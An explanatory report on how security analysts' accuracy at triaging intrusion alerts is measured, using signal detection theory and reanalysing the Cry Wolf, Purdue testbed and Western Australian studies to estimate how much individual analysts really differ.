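# Individual differences among security analysts in alert triage and intrusion detection accuracy

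## How is an analyst's accuracy at judging alerts measured?

Security analysts monitor an organisation's computers and networks for signs of attack. Many work in a security operations centre, the team and tools an organisation uses to detect and respond to attacks. They usually start from alerts rather than raw network traffic. An intrusion detection system, software that monitors network or computer activity, raises an alert when something matches a known attack pattern or departs from the usual. In alert triage, an analyst makes the first decision on whether to escalate the alert for investigation or dismiss it.

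Triage often falls to junior staff, called first-line or Tier-1 analysts. Kersten, Beelen and colleagues, who studied such analysts at a commercial security operations centre, call their work critical to detecting attacks and note that researchers know little about how they do it. Some analysts catch more attacks than others, and some escalate far more harmless alerts. The size of these differences matters to anyone who hires or trains analysts. It also matters to researchers who test whether an AI system can break into a practice network while a few people defend it, because the result may depend on which people they recruited. Comparing analysts fairly requires a measure of accuracy that separates skill from caution and from the mix of alerts each analyst saw.

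### One alert, from arrival to decision

A common alert, "impossible travel", flags an account that logs in from two places too far apart for anyone to have made the trip between logins. Roden and Layman (2020) published 73 of these alerts in *Cry Wolf* for use in experiments. They based the alerts on real ones at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, where Roden had worked as an analyst. In one, an account logs in from Seattle and Moscow 1.75 hours apart.

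Training slides from a security firm, Black Hills Information Security's *Inside SOC Triage* (2025), break the job into reading the alert, gathering context, deciding, and writing down the reasons. For the Seattle and Moscow alert the reading is quick. Nobody flies that route in under two hours, so either one person only appears to be in two places or two people are using the account. The context takes longer:

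- Both logins came through ordinary telecom providers, which suggests that somebody was physically present in each city.
- The estimated chance that the user was on a virtual private network (VPN), a service that routes traffic through a server elsewhere and so disguises where the user is, stands at 0%.
- Over the past 24 hours Moscow accounts for 11 successful and 3 failed logins, Seattle for 4 and 1. A run of failures can mean that someone is guessing passwords, though people also mistype their own.
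- The written guidance that accompanies the alerts gives typical travel times between cities, and it lists Moscow as a city of high concern because of past attacks.

The analyst finds no innocent explanation and should escalate.

Another alert from the same set shows logins from Miami and London only 0.9 hours apart, which looks as suspicious on timing alone as the previous alert. The right decision is to dismiss it, because the Miami login came through a mobile carrier and a phone abroad often connects through its home country. The user is probably a traveller in London with an American phone. A VPN or a rented server can produce the same pattern. The guidance gives typical travel times, not minimums, so harmless logins can also trigger an alert when the gap between them is within 20 minutes of the normal travel time.

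Real triage is a little more flexible than most experiments, which usually ask for a yes or a no. Black Hills Information Security lists a third choice, "investigate further", for alerts that remain unclear. Layman and Roden (2023) used the impossible-travel alerts in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* and asked participants whether to escalate each one. They also offered "I don't know", but participants chose it for only 25 of 2,704 decisions, and the analysis excluded those 25.

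### The four outcomes and the rates built from them

With two possible truths and two possible decisions, every judged alert ends in one of four ways.

| | Analyst escalates | Analyst dismisses |
|---|---|---|
| The alert is a real attack | Hit | Miss |
| The alert is harmless | False alarm | Correct rejection |

An analyst's score depends partly on which alerts the test's designer classifies as harmless. *Investigating Cyber Performance* (Cole, 2021) tested analysts on a simulated intrusion detection system. The harmless alerts included normal activity that the software had mistaken for an attack, activity that only partly matched a known attack pattern, and real malicious activity aimed at a weakness that the organisation had already repaired. An analyst who escalates an alert of the last type has correctly spotted malicious activity, but the escalation still counts as a false alarm.

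Four quantities follow from counting outcomes:

- **Hit rate**: the share of real attacks that the analyst escalates, or hits ÷ (hits + misses).
- **False-alarm rate**: the share of harmless alerts that the analyst escalates, or false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct rejections).
- **Precision**: the share of escalated alerts that are real attacks, or hits ÷ (hits + false alarms).
- **Prevalence**: the share of all alerts that are real attacks.

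The hit rate alone does not measure skill, because an analyst who escalates every alert has a hit rate of 1 and also a false-alarm rate of 1. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the example of a memory test in which a person looks at 25 faces seen earlier and answers "yes" to all of them. The person may have an excellent memory or may be an amnesic who says yes to everything, and only a test that also includes unfamiliar faces can distinguish the two. Measuring an analyst's skill likewise requires harmless alerts as well as real attacks.

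### Signal detection theory

Even with both rates, analysts can be hard to compare. An analyst who catches more attacks than a colleague but also raises more false alarms may be less able and simply quicker to escalate. Signal detection theory separates ability from readiness to escalate. In *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, McClelland (2011) traces the theory to the wartime problem of spotting aircraft on radar.

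Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas (2023), in *The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense*, describe how an analyst weighs the information in an alert that points to a threat against the information that points away from one, and against the other alerts on the screen. The theory treats the result as a single number, the strength of the evidence for an attack. Real attacks produce stronger evidence on average, but a stealthy attack can look unremarkable and a traveller's phone can look suspicious, so the distributions of evidence strength for attacks and harmless alerts overlap. In the simplest version, both distributions are normal (bell-shaped) with the same standard deviation, which serves as the unit of measurement.

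The analyst then needs a threshold for how strong the evidence must be to escalate an alert. Because the curves overlap, no threshold avoids all errors. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also produces more false alarms. The hit rate is the share of the area under the attack curve that lies above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the same share for the harmless curve.

Nobody can observe the curves directly, but the two rates are enough to calculate the distances between them. The calculation uses the function z, which converts a share into a number of standard deviations. The value z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area under the curve to its left. Thus z(0.50) is 0, shares above one half give positive values, and shares below one half give negative ones. Any spreadsheet can compute z.

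Sensitivity: **d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)**

Response bias: **c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]**

Sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves. A d′ of 0 means the analyst cannot tell attacks from harmless alerts. Response bias, c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the centres. It is negative for analysts who escalate readily and positive for those who escalate reluctantly.

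For example, Cole found an average hit rate of 0.84 and an average false-alarm rate of 0.32 among 16 analysts at Purdue University. For these rates, z(0.84) is about 0.99 and z(0.32) is about −0.47.

d′ = 0.99 − (−0.47) ≈ 1.46

c = −½ (0.99 − 0.47) ≈ −0.26

On the evidence scale, 32% of harmless alerts lie above the analyst's threshold, so the threshold is 0.47 standard deviations above the centre of the harmless curve. Since 84% of attacks also lie above it, it is 0.99 standard deviations below the centre of the attack curve. The centres are therefore 1.46 standard deviations apart. The midpoint between them is 0.73 above the harmless centre, and the threshold is 0.26 below that midpoint, so the analyst leans towards escalating. The best threshold depends on how harmful misses and false alarms are.

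A second analyst with the same d′ of 1.46 could have a c of +0.50 and would then escalate only 59% of attacks and 11% of harmless alerts. According to the theory, the two analysts distinguish attacks from harmless activity equally well and differ only in how much evidence they want before escalating an alert.

### Names that mean two things

Papers on this subject use the same terms to mean different things, so a reader who interprets one paper's numbers using another paper's definitions can be badly misled.

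"Sensitivity" is the most confusing term because it has two meanings. In signal detection theory it means d′, but in medicine, as McClelland notes, it means the hit rate. Layman and Roden use the medical meaning for analysts. An analyst who escalates every alert has perfect sensitivity in the medical sense but a d′ of zero.

"False alarm rate" may describe the person or the software. Layman and Roden compare a group at a "50% false alarm rate" with a group at 86%, but their rate is the share of all alerts that were harmless, which the participants did not influence. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, collected further definitions from research on detection software. Some papers use the term for the share of attacks missed, and others for the average or sum of two different error rates. Erbacher also found papers that use "detection rate"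 for the hit rate, for precision, and for the share of harmless events correctly passed over. One survey compared such figures as though they measured the same thing.

From here on, "sensitivity" means only d′, "hit rate" means the share of attacks that the analyst escalates, and "false-alarm rate" refers only to the analyst's false alarms. The "false-alert share" is the share of the software's alerts that are harmless, which equals one minus prevalence.

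The word "criterion" is a smaller source of confusion. A teaching page from Claremont Graduate University measures it from the centre of the harmless curve, whereas c is measured from the midpoint between the two curves. In the page's example, a person with a hit rate of 0.82 and a false-alarm rate of 0.24 has a criterion of 0.71. A reader used to c would take that for marked reluctance to say yes, but the same person's c is about −0.10, which is close to neutral and slightly on the side of saying yes.

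### Why percent correct misleads

The most obvious measure is the share of all decisions that were right, usually called accuracy or percent correct. Because attacks are rare, it can be misleading. If 5% of alerts are attacks, an analyst who dismisses every alert without reading it is right 95% of the time but misses every attack.

The analyst in the worked example has a much lower percent correct. Out of 1,000 alerts at 5% prevalence, 50 are attacks, and the analyst escalates 42 of them. The analyst also escalates 304 of the 950 harmless alerts and dismisses the other 646. That makes 688 correct decisions, or 69%, which is 26 points lower than the score of someone who dismisses every alert and finds no attacks.

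Percent correct also distorts comparisons between analysts who don't dismiss every alert. The more reluctant analyst described above, with the same d′ and a c of +0.50, scores about 88% on these 1,000 alerts. That is 19 points higher than the first analyst's score, entirely because of the higher threshold, but the second analyst misses 20 attacks instead of 8. A manager who ranked staff by percent correct would still rank the second analyst higher.

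Erbacher objects that percent correct gives a dismissed harmless event the same weight as a detected attack, although the dismissal has no value and a successful attack costs an organisation an average of $3.92 million, according to an estimate Erbacher cites. Erbacher concludes that accuracy should not be used in this field. That conclusion is a bit strong for experiments in which half the alerts are attacks, because dismissing every alert scores only 50%. Even in those experiments, however, bias affects the score. Wixted compares two people who have the same d′ of 2.0 on a balanced test. One has a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16, and scores 84% correct. The other has rates of 0.98 and 0.50, and scores 74%.

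### How precision falls when attacks are rare

Precision is what the senior analyst who receives the escalated alerts cares about, since it determines how much of the next stage's time goes on nothing. It is a poor guide to the skill of the person who escalated them. Written in terms of the other quantities,

precision = (prevalence × hit rate) ÷ [prevalence × hit rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate].

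In the table, the analyst has the same hit rate (0.84) and false-alarm rate (0.32) as in the worked example, and only the share of alerts that are attacks changes.

| Prevalence | Attacks escalated, per 1,000 alerts | Harmless alerts escalated, per 1,000 alerts | Precision | Percent correct | Percent correct if the analyst dismisses everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 420 | 160 | 72% | 76% | 50% |
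| 14% | 118 | 275 | 30% | 70% | 86% |
| 5% | 42 | 304 | 12% | 69% | 95% |
| 1% | 8 | 317 | 3% | 68% | 99% |

Precision drops from nearly three in four to about one in forty with no change in the analyst. Even very good detectors have low precision when what they detect is rare. McClelland gives the example of a drug test with a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, applied to a workforce in which 2% use drugs. Of every 1,000 employees, 19 users and 49 non-users test positive, so only 28% of positive results are correct. Stefan Axelsson applied this reasoning to intrusion detection software in 2000, under the name of the base-rate fallacy, and Erbacher argues that the field has since largely forgotten it.

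The lower rows of the table are the realistic ones, because the literature that Layman and Roden review puts the typical share of false alerts above 90% and often as high as 99%. Prevalence also differs between workplaces and can change within one, for instance when software closes benign alerts before an analyst sees them, as some of the systems reviewed in *CORTEX* (2025) now do.

Layman and Roden's experiment shows that a change in the proportion of alerts that are attacks can easily be mistaken for a difference between people. Their 51 participants came mostly from computing courses and mailing lists at one university. One group judged 25 attacks and 25 harmless alerts, and the other judged 7 attacks and 43 harmless alerts. Mean precision was 0.80 in the first group and 0.42 in the second. Layman and Roden suggest that the second group saw too few attacks to learn what one looks like,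 or that its members escalated extra alerts to be safe.

Both suggestions may be right, but the difference in prevalence could explain almost all of the fall in precision. The first group's mean hit rate (0.78) and mean percent correct (75%) imply a mean false-alarm rate of about 0.28. With those hit and false-alarm rates, the formula gives a precision of 0.74 at a prevalence of 50% and 0.31 at 14%. The second group's median precision was 0.33. Its mean false-alarm rate works out at about 0.23, if anything lower than the first group's. Its members escalated more harmless alerts, roughly ten each against seven, because they had more of them to judge. Precision is therefore a valid way to compare analysts only when they have judged alerts with the same prevalence.

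### Where d′ and c run into trouble

The formulas for hit rate and false-alarm rate do not include prevalence, so the formulas for d′ and c do not either, although people may still change their behaviour when attacks become rare. d′ is therefore the best single figure for comparing analysts, but it has weaknesses that directly affect triage studies.

d′ can't be computed for an analyst who catches every attack in the test or raises no false alarms, because z has no finite value at 0 or 1. The usual correction is based on the assumption that a longer test would have produced an error. In the version Wixted gives, a hit rate of 1 becomes 1 − 0.5/N, where N is the number of attacks in the test, and a false-alarm rate of 0 becomes 0.5/N, where N is the number of harmless alerts. With 25 attacks, a perfect hit rate becomes 0.98. Wixted adds that if many participants need the correction, the problem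 is the test, which may be too easy or too short.

The correction does not make d′ precise when a test contains very few attacks. Cole gave each analyst 40 alerts, of which two were attacks. That 5% prevalence is close to working conditions, but each analyst's hit rate could only be 0, 0.5 or 1. The correction changes these to 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. For an analyst with a false-alarm rate of 0.32, the possible values of d′ are then −0.21, 0.47 and 1.14, so detecting one more attack raises d′ by about 0.67. In a test with 25 attacks, going from 20 hits to 21 raises it by only 0.15. Cole reported neither d′ nor response bias, reasoning that so few attacks probably violated the assumptions behind both. The d′ of 1.46 in the worked example therefore describes the group's average rates, not the average of sixteen individual scores. No analyst in that test with a false-alarm rate of 0.32 could have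 reached it after correction.

A test that copies the workplace has few attacks, so it provides little information about any one analyst's hit rate. Including many attacks allows the hit rate to be measured well, but under conditions that analysts rarely encounter.

The assumption of equal spread can also fail, because attacks may well vary more than harmless alerts do, from the blatant to the nearly invisible. If the attack curve has its centre at 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, while the harmless curve keeps a standard deviation of 1, an analyst with a threshold at 0.5 has a hit rate of 0.75 and a false-alarm rate of 0.31, which gives a d′ of 1.17. If the same analyst's threshold moves to 1.5, the rates become 0.50 and 0.07, and d′ becomes 1.50. This change in bias, which d′ is supposed to exclude, has raised d′ by more than a quarter with no change in the analyst's ability.

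Revealing this problem requires several pairs of rates from the same person, because equal-spread curves can be drawn to fit any single pair. Plotted as points, the pairs trace a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows how the hit rate rises with the false-alarm rate as the threshold is lowered. Guessing gives a straight diagonal, and better discrimination bows the curve further above it. The area under the curve measures discrimination without assuming normal curves or equal spread, and Wixted considers it often the more robust choice in applied work. Analysts can supply the extra pairs in a single test by rating their confidence in each decision. A researcher can then count only the most confident escalations as a strict threshold, add the less confident ones for a looser threshold, and continue down the scale. Layman and Roden collected confidence ratings on a five-point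 scale but reported hit rates, precision and percent correct instead of a curve.

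## How widely did hit rates and false-alarm rates vary in alert-triage experiments?

Nearly all the published figures on how individuals differ at alert triage come from two experiments, which together tested only 67 people, most of them students. The group averages were fairly similar, with mean hit rates between 0.69 and 0.84 and mean false-alarm rates between 0.23 and 0.32. Individuals varied much more. In every group, at least one person caught all the attacks and another caught less than a third of them. The standard deviation (SD) in the table shows how far people typically fell from their group's average.

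| Group | People | Attacks among the alerts judged | Mean hit rate (SD) | Lowest and highest hit rate | Mean false-alarm rate | Lowest and highest percent correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layman and Roden, first group | 25 | 25 of 50 | 0.78 (0.19) | 0.31, 1.00 | about 0.28 | 50%, 92% |
| Layman and Roden, second group | 26 | 7 of 50 | 0.69 (0.25) | 0.29, 1.00 | about 0.23 | 48%, 98% |
| Cole | 16 | 2 of 40 | 0.84 (0.30) | 0, 1.00 | 0.32 | 38%, 95% |

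### The Cry Wolf experiment

Layman and Roden ran their experiment in campus computer labs in autumn 2019, using a web application called Cry Wolf. Participants played junior analysts. After five training alerts with explained answers, they judged 50 impossible-travel alerts and could open the written guidance at any time. Nobody told them how many of the alerts were attacks or whether their answers were right. Two extra alerts stated which answer to give, to catch people who were clicking without reading. The analysis excluded the one person who failed this check.

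Everyone in a group judged the same alerts in a random order, so differences within a group can't come from one person getting easier alerts than another.

Hit rates varied widely within the second group. The median was 0.86, so half the group caught at least six of the seven attacks. The mean was only 0.69, so the other half must have caught fewer than four on average. The first group's median and mean were closer together, at 0.83 and 0.78. Layman and Roden found no statistically significant difference in hit rates between the two groups.

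Their results leave out false-alarm rates, so the averages in the table come from percent correct:

percent correct = prevalence × hit rate + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − false-alarm rate).

Accuracy equals prevalence × hit rate + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − false-alarm rate). For the first group, 0.75 = 0.50 × 0.78 + 0.50 × (1 − false-alarm rate), so the false-alarm rate is 0.28. For the second, 0.76 = 0.14 × 0.69 + 0.86 × (1 − false-alarm rate), so it is 0.23. The earlier finding that prevalence explains most of the fall in precision between the groups is based on these rates.

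The published extremes also set limits on individual false-alarm rates. The highest precision in each group was 1.00, so at least one person in each group raised no false alarms. The lowest scorer in the second group got 48% of the alerts right and so made about 26 errors. Nobody in that group missed more than five attacks, so this person raised false alarms on at least 21 of the 43 harmless alerts. False-alarm rates in the second group therefore ranged from zero to about one half or higher.

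Differences in readiness to escalate can't account for all of this variation. The best participant in the second group made one error in 50 alerts. With the usual correction for perfect rates, that person's d′ was between 3.3 and 3.5, depending on whether the error was a miss or a false alarm. The lowest scorer made 26 errors and had a d′ of at most about 1.2, however those errors were divided between misses and false alarms. These two people are the extremes of a group of 26, so chance will have widened the gap, but two people with equal ability and different thresholds would be very unlikely to differ this much.

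### The same decisions under two answer keys

The Cry Wolf results exist in two versions, which score the same participants with different answer keys (lists of which alerts count as attacks). Roden's 2019 master's thesis, *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*, counts 25 of the 73 alerts as attacks and 48 as harmless, while the 2023 paper counts 30 and 43. Roden and Layman's 2020 paper describing the alerts gives the 2023 totals, but its counts for the separate scenarios add up to the thesis totals. It also gives the second group seven attacks in one place and six in another.

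The second group's hit rates varied more than twice as much under the later key as under the earlier one, even though the people and their decisions were the same. Under the earlier key, they saw only two attacks, one of which Roden had designed to be obvious, and caught 98% of them on average (SD 0.10). Under the later key, they saw seven attacks and caught 69% (SD 0.25).

If the two original attacks kept their label, participants escalated about 57% of the five alerts newly labeled as attacks. These five harder attacks revealed differences between participants that the two easy ones had not. A participant who caught only the two original attacks would have scored two out of seven, the lowest hit rate in the group.

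The false-alarm rates changed much less. Roden reports specificity (one minus the false-alarm rate), which gives a mean false-alarm rate of 0.32 (SD 0.19) in the first group and 0.26 (SD 0.14) in the second. These figures are the only direct measurements of how much false-alarm rates varied in this experiment, and they also support the rates derived above. Each member of the second group had escalated about three of the five relabelled alerts. Counting those as hits lowers the group's false-alarm rate from 0.26 to about 0.22, close to the 0.23 obtained from percent correct.

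The first group's count of attacks probably changed as well. Its members saw all 25 original attacks and a random 25 of the 48 alerts then labelled harmless, which should have included two or three of the relabelled alerts. Layman and Roden still give 25 attacks for this group, but with 25 attacks every hit rate would be a multiple of 0.04, and neither the lowest (0.31) nor the median (0.83) is. Both fit a total of 29 attacks, with 9 and 24 caught. This is only an inference, because dropping "I don't know" answers could also produce such rates.

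Using 29 attacks makes little difference. The first group's false-alarm rate rises from 0.28 to 0.29, and the precision expected from the group's average rates rises from 0.74 to 0.79, closer to the 0.80 that Layman and Roden measured.

Under the earlier key, mean precision was 0.75 in the first group and 0.17 in the second. Someone with the first group's hit rate (0.84) and false-alarm rate (0.32) would have a precision of 0.72 when half the alerts are attacks and 0.10 when 4% are. The difference in prevalence alone would therefore lower precision by slightly more than Roden found.

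### Who the Cry Wolf participants were

Roden recruited 52 people. Forty-one came from two university courses, one on web page development and one on information security. Nine answered a recruitment email to students and Roden's fellow master's students, and two were family members. Before the experiment, all of them took a seven-question quiz on computer networking, and ten got at least five questions right. Roden classified two participants as having professional experience in security.

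Many of the students took part for course credit, and Roden suspected that several of them rushed, so some of the spread may reflect differences in effort. A low score from a student who rushed is a poor guide to how that student would do in a paid job.

The comparison between the two groups is also weakened because the assignment was not fully random, although Layman and Roden describe it that way. Roden explains in the thesis that a mix-up with the login slips put all 20 students from the security course in the first group, and that later recruits evened up the numbers. Most of the first group had therefore been studying information security, while the second group contained more of the people who had volunteered by email. A difference between the groups in average or spread could come from the prevalence of attacks or from who was in each group.

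Roden also found that the two participants with a security background had much higher precision than the novices, 0.77 against 0.49, and attributed the difference to expertise. But both were in the first group, where half the alerts were attacks and the average precision was 0.75. Their hit rate of 0.90 and false-alarm rate of 0.28 were a little better than that group's averages of 0.84 and 0.32, but two people are too few for this to be strong evidence of an effect of expertise.

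### Cole's sixteen analysts

Cole's study used a more demanding task and people with more relevant experience. The task was the Cyber Intruder Alert Testbed, a simulated intrusion detection system that the US Air Force developed for research and modelled on commercial products. An alert in Cry Wolf fits in a small table, whereas analysts using the Air Force testbed have to look for evidence in separate tabs for a database of known attack patterns, a list of network addresses and the recorded network traffic. An alert counts as a threat only if every element of the attack pattern is present, so analysts have to check four to six pieces of evidence.

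Cole shortened the standard set from 90 alerts to 40. The alerts arrived ten at a time, every two minutes, and participants had as long as they wanted to classify them. The two attacks were the 23rd alert and the last. Participants used the tools to look up information 145 times on average, but one person did so 20 times and another 315 times.

Cole screened the participants, 16 volunteers from Purdue University, for experience with intrusion detection systems. They had between one and ten years of experience, with a median of three. Cole describes them as actual network analysts, but they were recruited through a campus newsletter and emails to students, professors and the university's IT department, so the sample probably includes people who know these systems from study or research as well as people who monitor them for a living.

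False-alarm rates varied about as much as in Cry Wolf. The mean was 0.32 and the SD 0.19, the same as Roden's thesis reports for the first Cry Wolf group. One analyst escalated none of the 38 harmless alerts and another escalated 25. The two studies used very different tasks and participants, so the spread is less likely to be peculiar to one set of alerts. Part of each SD is sampling noise, because nobody judged more than 48 harmless alerts.

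The hit rates are on much weaker ground. Cole gives totals and not individual scores, but the totals are enough to reconstruct how many attacks each person caught. The 16 analysts had 32 chances to catch an attack and took 27 of them, and at least one analyst caught none. Only two arrangements fit:

- Twelve people caught both attacks, three caught one, and one caught none. The SD of the number caught would be 0.60.
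- Thirteen people caught both, one caught one, and two caught none. The SD would be 0.70.

Cole reports an SD of 0.60, so the first arrangement is the right one. The hit-rate SD of 0.30, the largest in the table at the start of this section, is based on five missed alerts among four people. If one of the four had been a little luckier, the SD would have been noticeably smaller.

### Why percent correct put the wrong person on top

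The same totals show that the analyst with no false alarms got the highest score, 95%, or 38 of 40 alerts. This analyst got 38 right by dismissing all the harmless alerts. Catching even one attack would have raised the total to 39, which nobody achieved, so this analyst must be the one person who missed both attacks.

One participant in Cole's sample dismissed every alert and had the highest score, either alone or tied. We can't tell from the totals whether this person examined the alerts carefully and judged them all harmless, or hardly examined them.

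The analyst with 25 false alarms correctly dismissed only 13 harmless alerts. The lowest score in the study was 15 out of 40, so this analyst must also have caught both attacks. Ranking by percent correct therefore placed an analyst who caught every attack last or joint last, and the analyst who caught none first or joint first.

Neither person did the job well. Someone who escalates 27 alerts to find two attacks has done little to narrow the search. But an employer who worries mainly about missed attacks would rank these two people in the opposite order.

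Cole reported hit rates and false-alarm rates because percent correct can hide missed attacks, but kept percent correct as the main outcome because it covers every kind of right and wrong decision. With 38 harmless alerts and only two attacks, almost all the variation in percent correct came from false alarms. The number of harmless alerts that people correctly dismissed had an SD of 7.19, while the number of attacks they caught had an SD of 0.60.

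The study's correlations are consistent with this. Slowness on one of Cole's attention tests correlated at −0.65 with percent correct and at +0.65 with the false-alarm rate, so the two outcomes are nearly the same measurement with the sign reversed. Cole's main result, that two tests of attention and mental flexibility predict 53% to 60% of the variance in performance, is best understood as being about who escalates harmless alerts. It may well be useful for that, but it provides very little evidence about who catches attacks.

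### Experts and novices

Neither experiment had enough experts and novices to compare them properly. In *Effects of cyber security knowledge on attack detection*, Ben-Asher and Gonzalez (2015) set out to make that comparison by building a simplified intrusion detection system and testing people with and without knowledge of cyber security. According to Roden, each scenario consisted of 20 network events, with a new one appearing every ten seconds, and participants had to decide whether the sequence amounted to an attack. Four scenarios contained an attack, such as a defaced website or the theft of confidential data, and a fifth contained none.

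People who knew more about security correctly identified more of the malicious events and mislabelled fewer of the harmless ones. They probably had a higher d′, because merely being more reluctant to call events malicious would have lowered their hit rate as well.

Novices also seem to have wanted less evidence than experts. Cole reproduces a result from the study showing that novices declared an attack sooner than experts, after identifying fewer malicious events. According to Layman and Roden's summary, familiarity with the network under attack improved the accuracy of decisions more than general expertise did.

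This is good evidence that experts do better than novices, and it suggests that the average student in Cry Wolf would do worse than the average professional at the same task. It doesn't show how much experts differ from one another, which matters more to anyone putting together a small team of professionals. A study can find the same gap between two groups whether the people within each are nearly identical or vary so much that the best novices beat many of the experts.

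Cole also notes that false-alarm rates were lower in Ben-Asher and Gonzalez's study than at Purdue, and attributes this to how rare attacks were in the Purdue task. That is possible, but in Cry Wolf the group that saw few attacks had, if anything, the lower false-alarm rate. Another possible explanation is that the Purdue task was harder.

### Other testbeds

Several other studies have used the Air Force testbed. According to Cole, most experiments in this field change something about the task and compare group averages, and very few try to measure differences between individuals. An experimenter testing whether a new display helps, for example, will treat variation between people as noise and average it out.

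In *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense*, Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas (2023) found three simulations built to study how well analysts sustain attention. All three belonged to the US Air Force, and they concluded that civilian researchers could not obtain them. Their count leaves out the testbed that Cole used, which did reach a civilian university. The earliest of the three Air Force simulations had 20 participants, both military and civilian defenders, who watched for three memorised combinations of network address and port number, and for traffic on a graph to cross a red line.

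A task like that tests whether people notice something they already know to look for. Triage also requires judging whether an ambiguous alert is harmless. By the reviewers' count, the task left out eight of the eleven core skills that the US Department of Defense expects of its network defence analysts. Even if individual scores were available, they would measure attention more than triage ability.

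The same three researchers then built the Western Australian Cyber Defense Task as a civilian alternative. Guidetti and colleagues tested it on 25 people from a cyber security research cooperative and a pool of trainee government analysts. Participants watched three screens at once for an hour. They looked for flickering icons that meant someone had touched a decoy file, rated the severity of incoming alerts, and reported any network address that had produced too many alerts.

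This sample looks more like the working profession than the other two. The men averaged 6.4 years in cyber security and the women 5.0, close to the industry averages. The published results can't be compared with those of Layman and Roden or Cole. The main score divides hits by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms, leaving out the correct rejections needed to calculate a false-alarm rate. The results also focus on how performance changed over the hour. They show that 24 of the 25 people followed the group's trend in each version of the task, but not how far apart their scores were.

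Guidetti and colleagues report high reliability for the task, with coefficients of 0.96 and 0.85 for its two versions, but these don't show whether the task ranks people consistently. The calculation averages all the participants together for each minute and then compares the odd minutes with the even ones, so it shows that the group's average follows a smooth course over time. The coefficients would look the same whether the same people performed best throughout or different people did at different times.

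### Whom the samples represent

The experiments whose participants were more like working analysts produced weaker data on individual accuracy. The Western Australian sample is closest to working analysts but gives no usable figures on individuals. Cole's volunteers had real experience, but each judged only two attacks. Only the first group in the Cry Wolf experiment saw enough attacks to measure individual hit rates with any precision, and most of that group were students on a single course.

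Layman and Roden argue that students are a reasonable stand-in for analysts because organisations often give triage to novices. This is plausible, since a first-line analyst in the first weeks of the job may know little more than a student who has taken an information security course. The argument is stronger for the judgements themselves than for motivation or knowledge of the network. New analysts also probably gain experience quickly, whereas the Cry Wolf participants had five practice alerts and then never learned whether they were right.

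A professional team might show a wider or a narrower range than these samples. Employers select and train their analysts, and the weakest may leave or move to other work, which should make a team more alike than a class of students. Cole's sample mixed people with one year of experience and people with ten, and a team of analysts at the same grade would probably vary less than that. But the Cry Wolf participants judged a single type of alert and had a guide to consult. Working analysts have more ways to differ because they handle many types of alert, and each analyst will know some types much better than others.

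## How much of the measured spread is real?

Some of the differences between people's scores in these experiments are due to luck. Someone who judges only a few attacks can easily score well above or below their usual level, so the measured spread overstates how much people really differ. A simple correction for luck leaves a large spread in the Cry Wolf hit rates and in Cole's false-alarm rates, but we can learn almost nothing about individuals from Cole's hit rates. It is less clear whether the remaining differences would last beyond one session, because no study of alert triage seems to have tested the same people twice.

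### Removing the sampling noise

An analyst who catches 80% of attacks in the long run will, in a test with seven attacks, catch all seven about one time in five and four or fewer about one time in seven. Identical analysts would therefore get quite different scores. This variation is sampling noise, and it adds to any real differences. The quantity of interest is the between-person spread, which is the SD of the hit rates that people would have if they judged an unlimited number of similar attacks.

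The size of the noise is predictable. If a person's long-run hit rate is p and the test contains n attacks, the measured rate varies around p with a variance (the square of the SD) of p(1−p)/n. Averaging this over everyone and subtracting it from the measured variance gives

true variance = [s² − m(1−m)/n] / (1 − 1/n)

where s is the measured SD, m is the mean and n is the number of alerts per person. The between-person spread is the square root of the result. The term m(1−m)/n is the variance that identical people would show. Because people do differ, the actual noise is slightly smaller than that, and dividing by 1 − 1/n makes up for it.

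In the first Cry Wolf group, s was 0.19, m was 0.78 and n was 25:

true variance = [0.0361 − 0.0069] / 0.96 ≈ 0.0305

The between-person spread is therefore about 0.17, or 0.18 if the group saw 29 attacks, as its published hit rates suggest. The same formula works for false-alarm rates, with harmless alerts in place of attacks.

| Scores | People | Alerts per person | Measured SD | SD that identical people would show | Between-person spread | Rough 95% range |
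|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cry Wolf hit rates, first group | 25 | 25 attacks | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.13 to 0.26 |
| Cry Wolf hit rates, second group | 26 | 7 attacks | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.32 |
| Cole's hit rates | 16 | 2 attacks | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.22 | no useful limits |
| Cole's false-alarm rates | 16 | 38 harmless alerts | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.12 to 0.29 |

The two Cry Wolf groups had SDs of 0.19 and 0.25 before the correction, but their spreads are similar after it, at 0.17 or 0.18. The second group's scores varied more mainly because its members saw only seven attacks. With the corrected spread, two participants picked at random would have long-run hit rates about 20 percentage points apart on average.

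The last column of the table gives a range for the real spread, to allow for the small number of people in each group. An SD measured on 16 people has a 95% range of about 0.74 to 1.55 times the estimate, and one measured on 25 people about 0.78 to 1.39 times. Each range in the column comes from multiplying the measured SD by these factors and then removing the noise. The ranges are approximate because the factors are exact only for normally distributed scores, and Layman and Roden found that their scores were not normally distributed. The ranges are also wide. For the first group, the upper end is roughly twice the lower end.

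The figure of 0.22 for Cole's hit rates deserves very little weight, because the data are compatible both with analysts who are equally good at catching attacks and with analysts who differ a great deal. If all 16 analysts had had an 84% chance of catching any attack, on average 11.4 of them would have caught both attacks, 4.2 would have caught one and 0.4 would have caught neither. The actual numbers were 12, 3 and 1. If the person who missed both attacks had caught one of them, the formula would have given a negative variance, which means no sign of real differences.

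The false-alarm rates are much more reliable, because each analyst judged 38 harmless alerts. The direct measurements in Roden's thesis give similar results after the same correction, with a between-person spread of 0.17 in the first Cry Wolf group and 0.13 in the second.

### What happens when some alerts are harder than others

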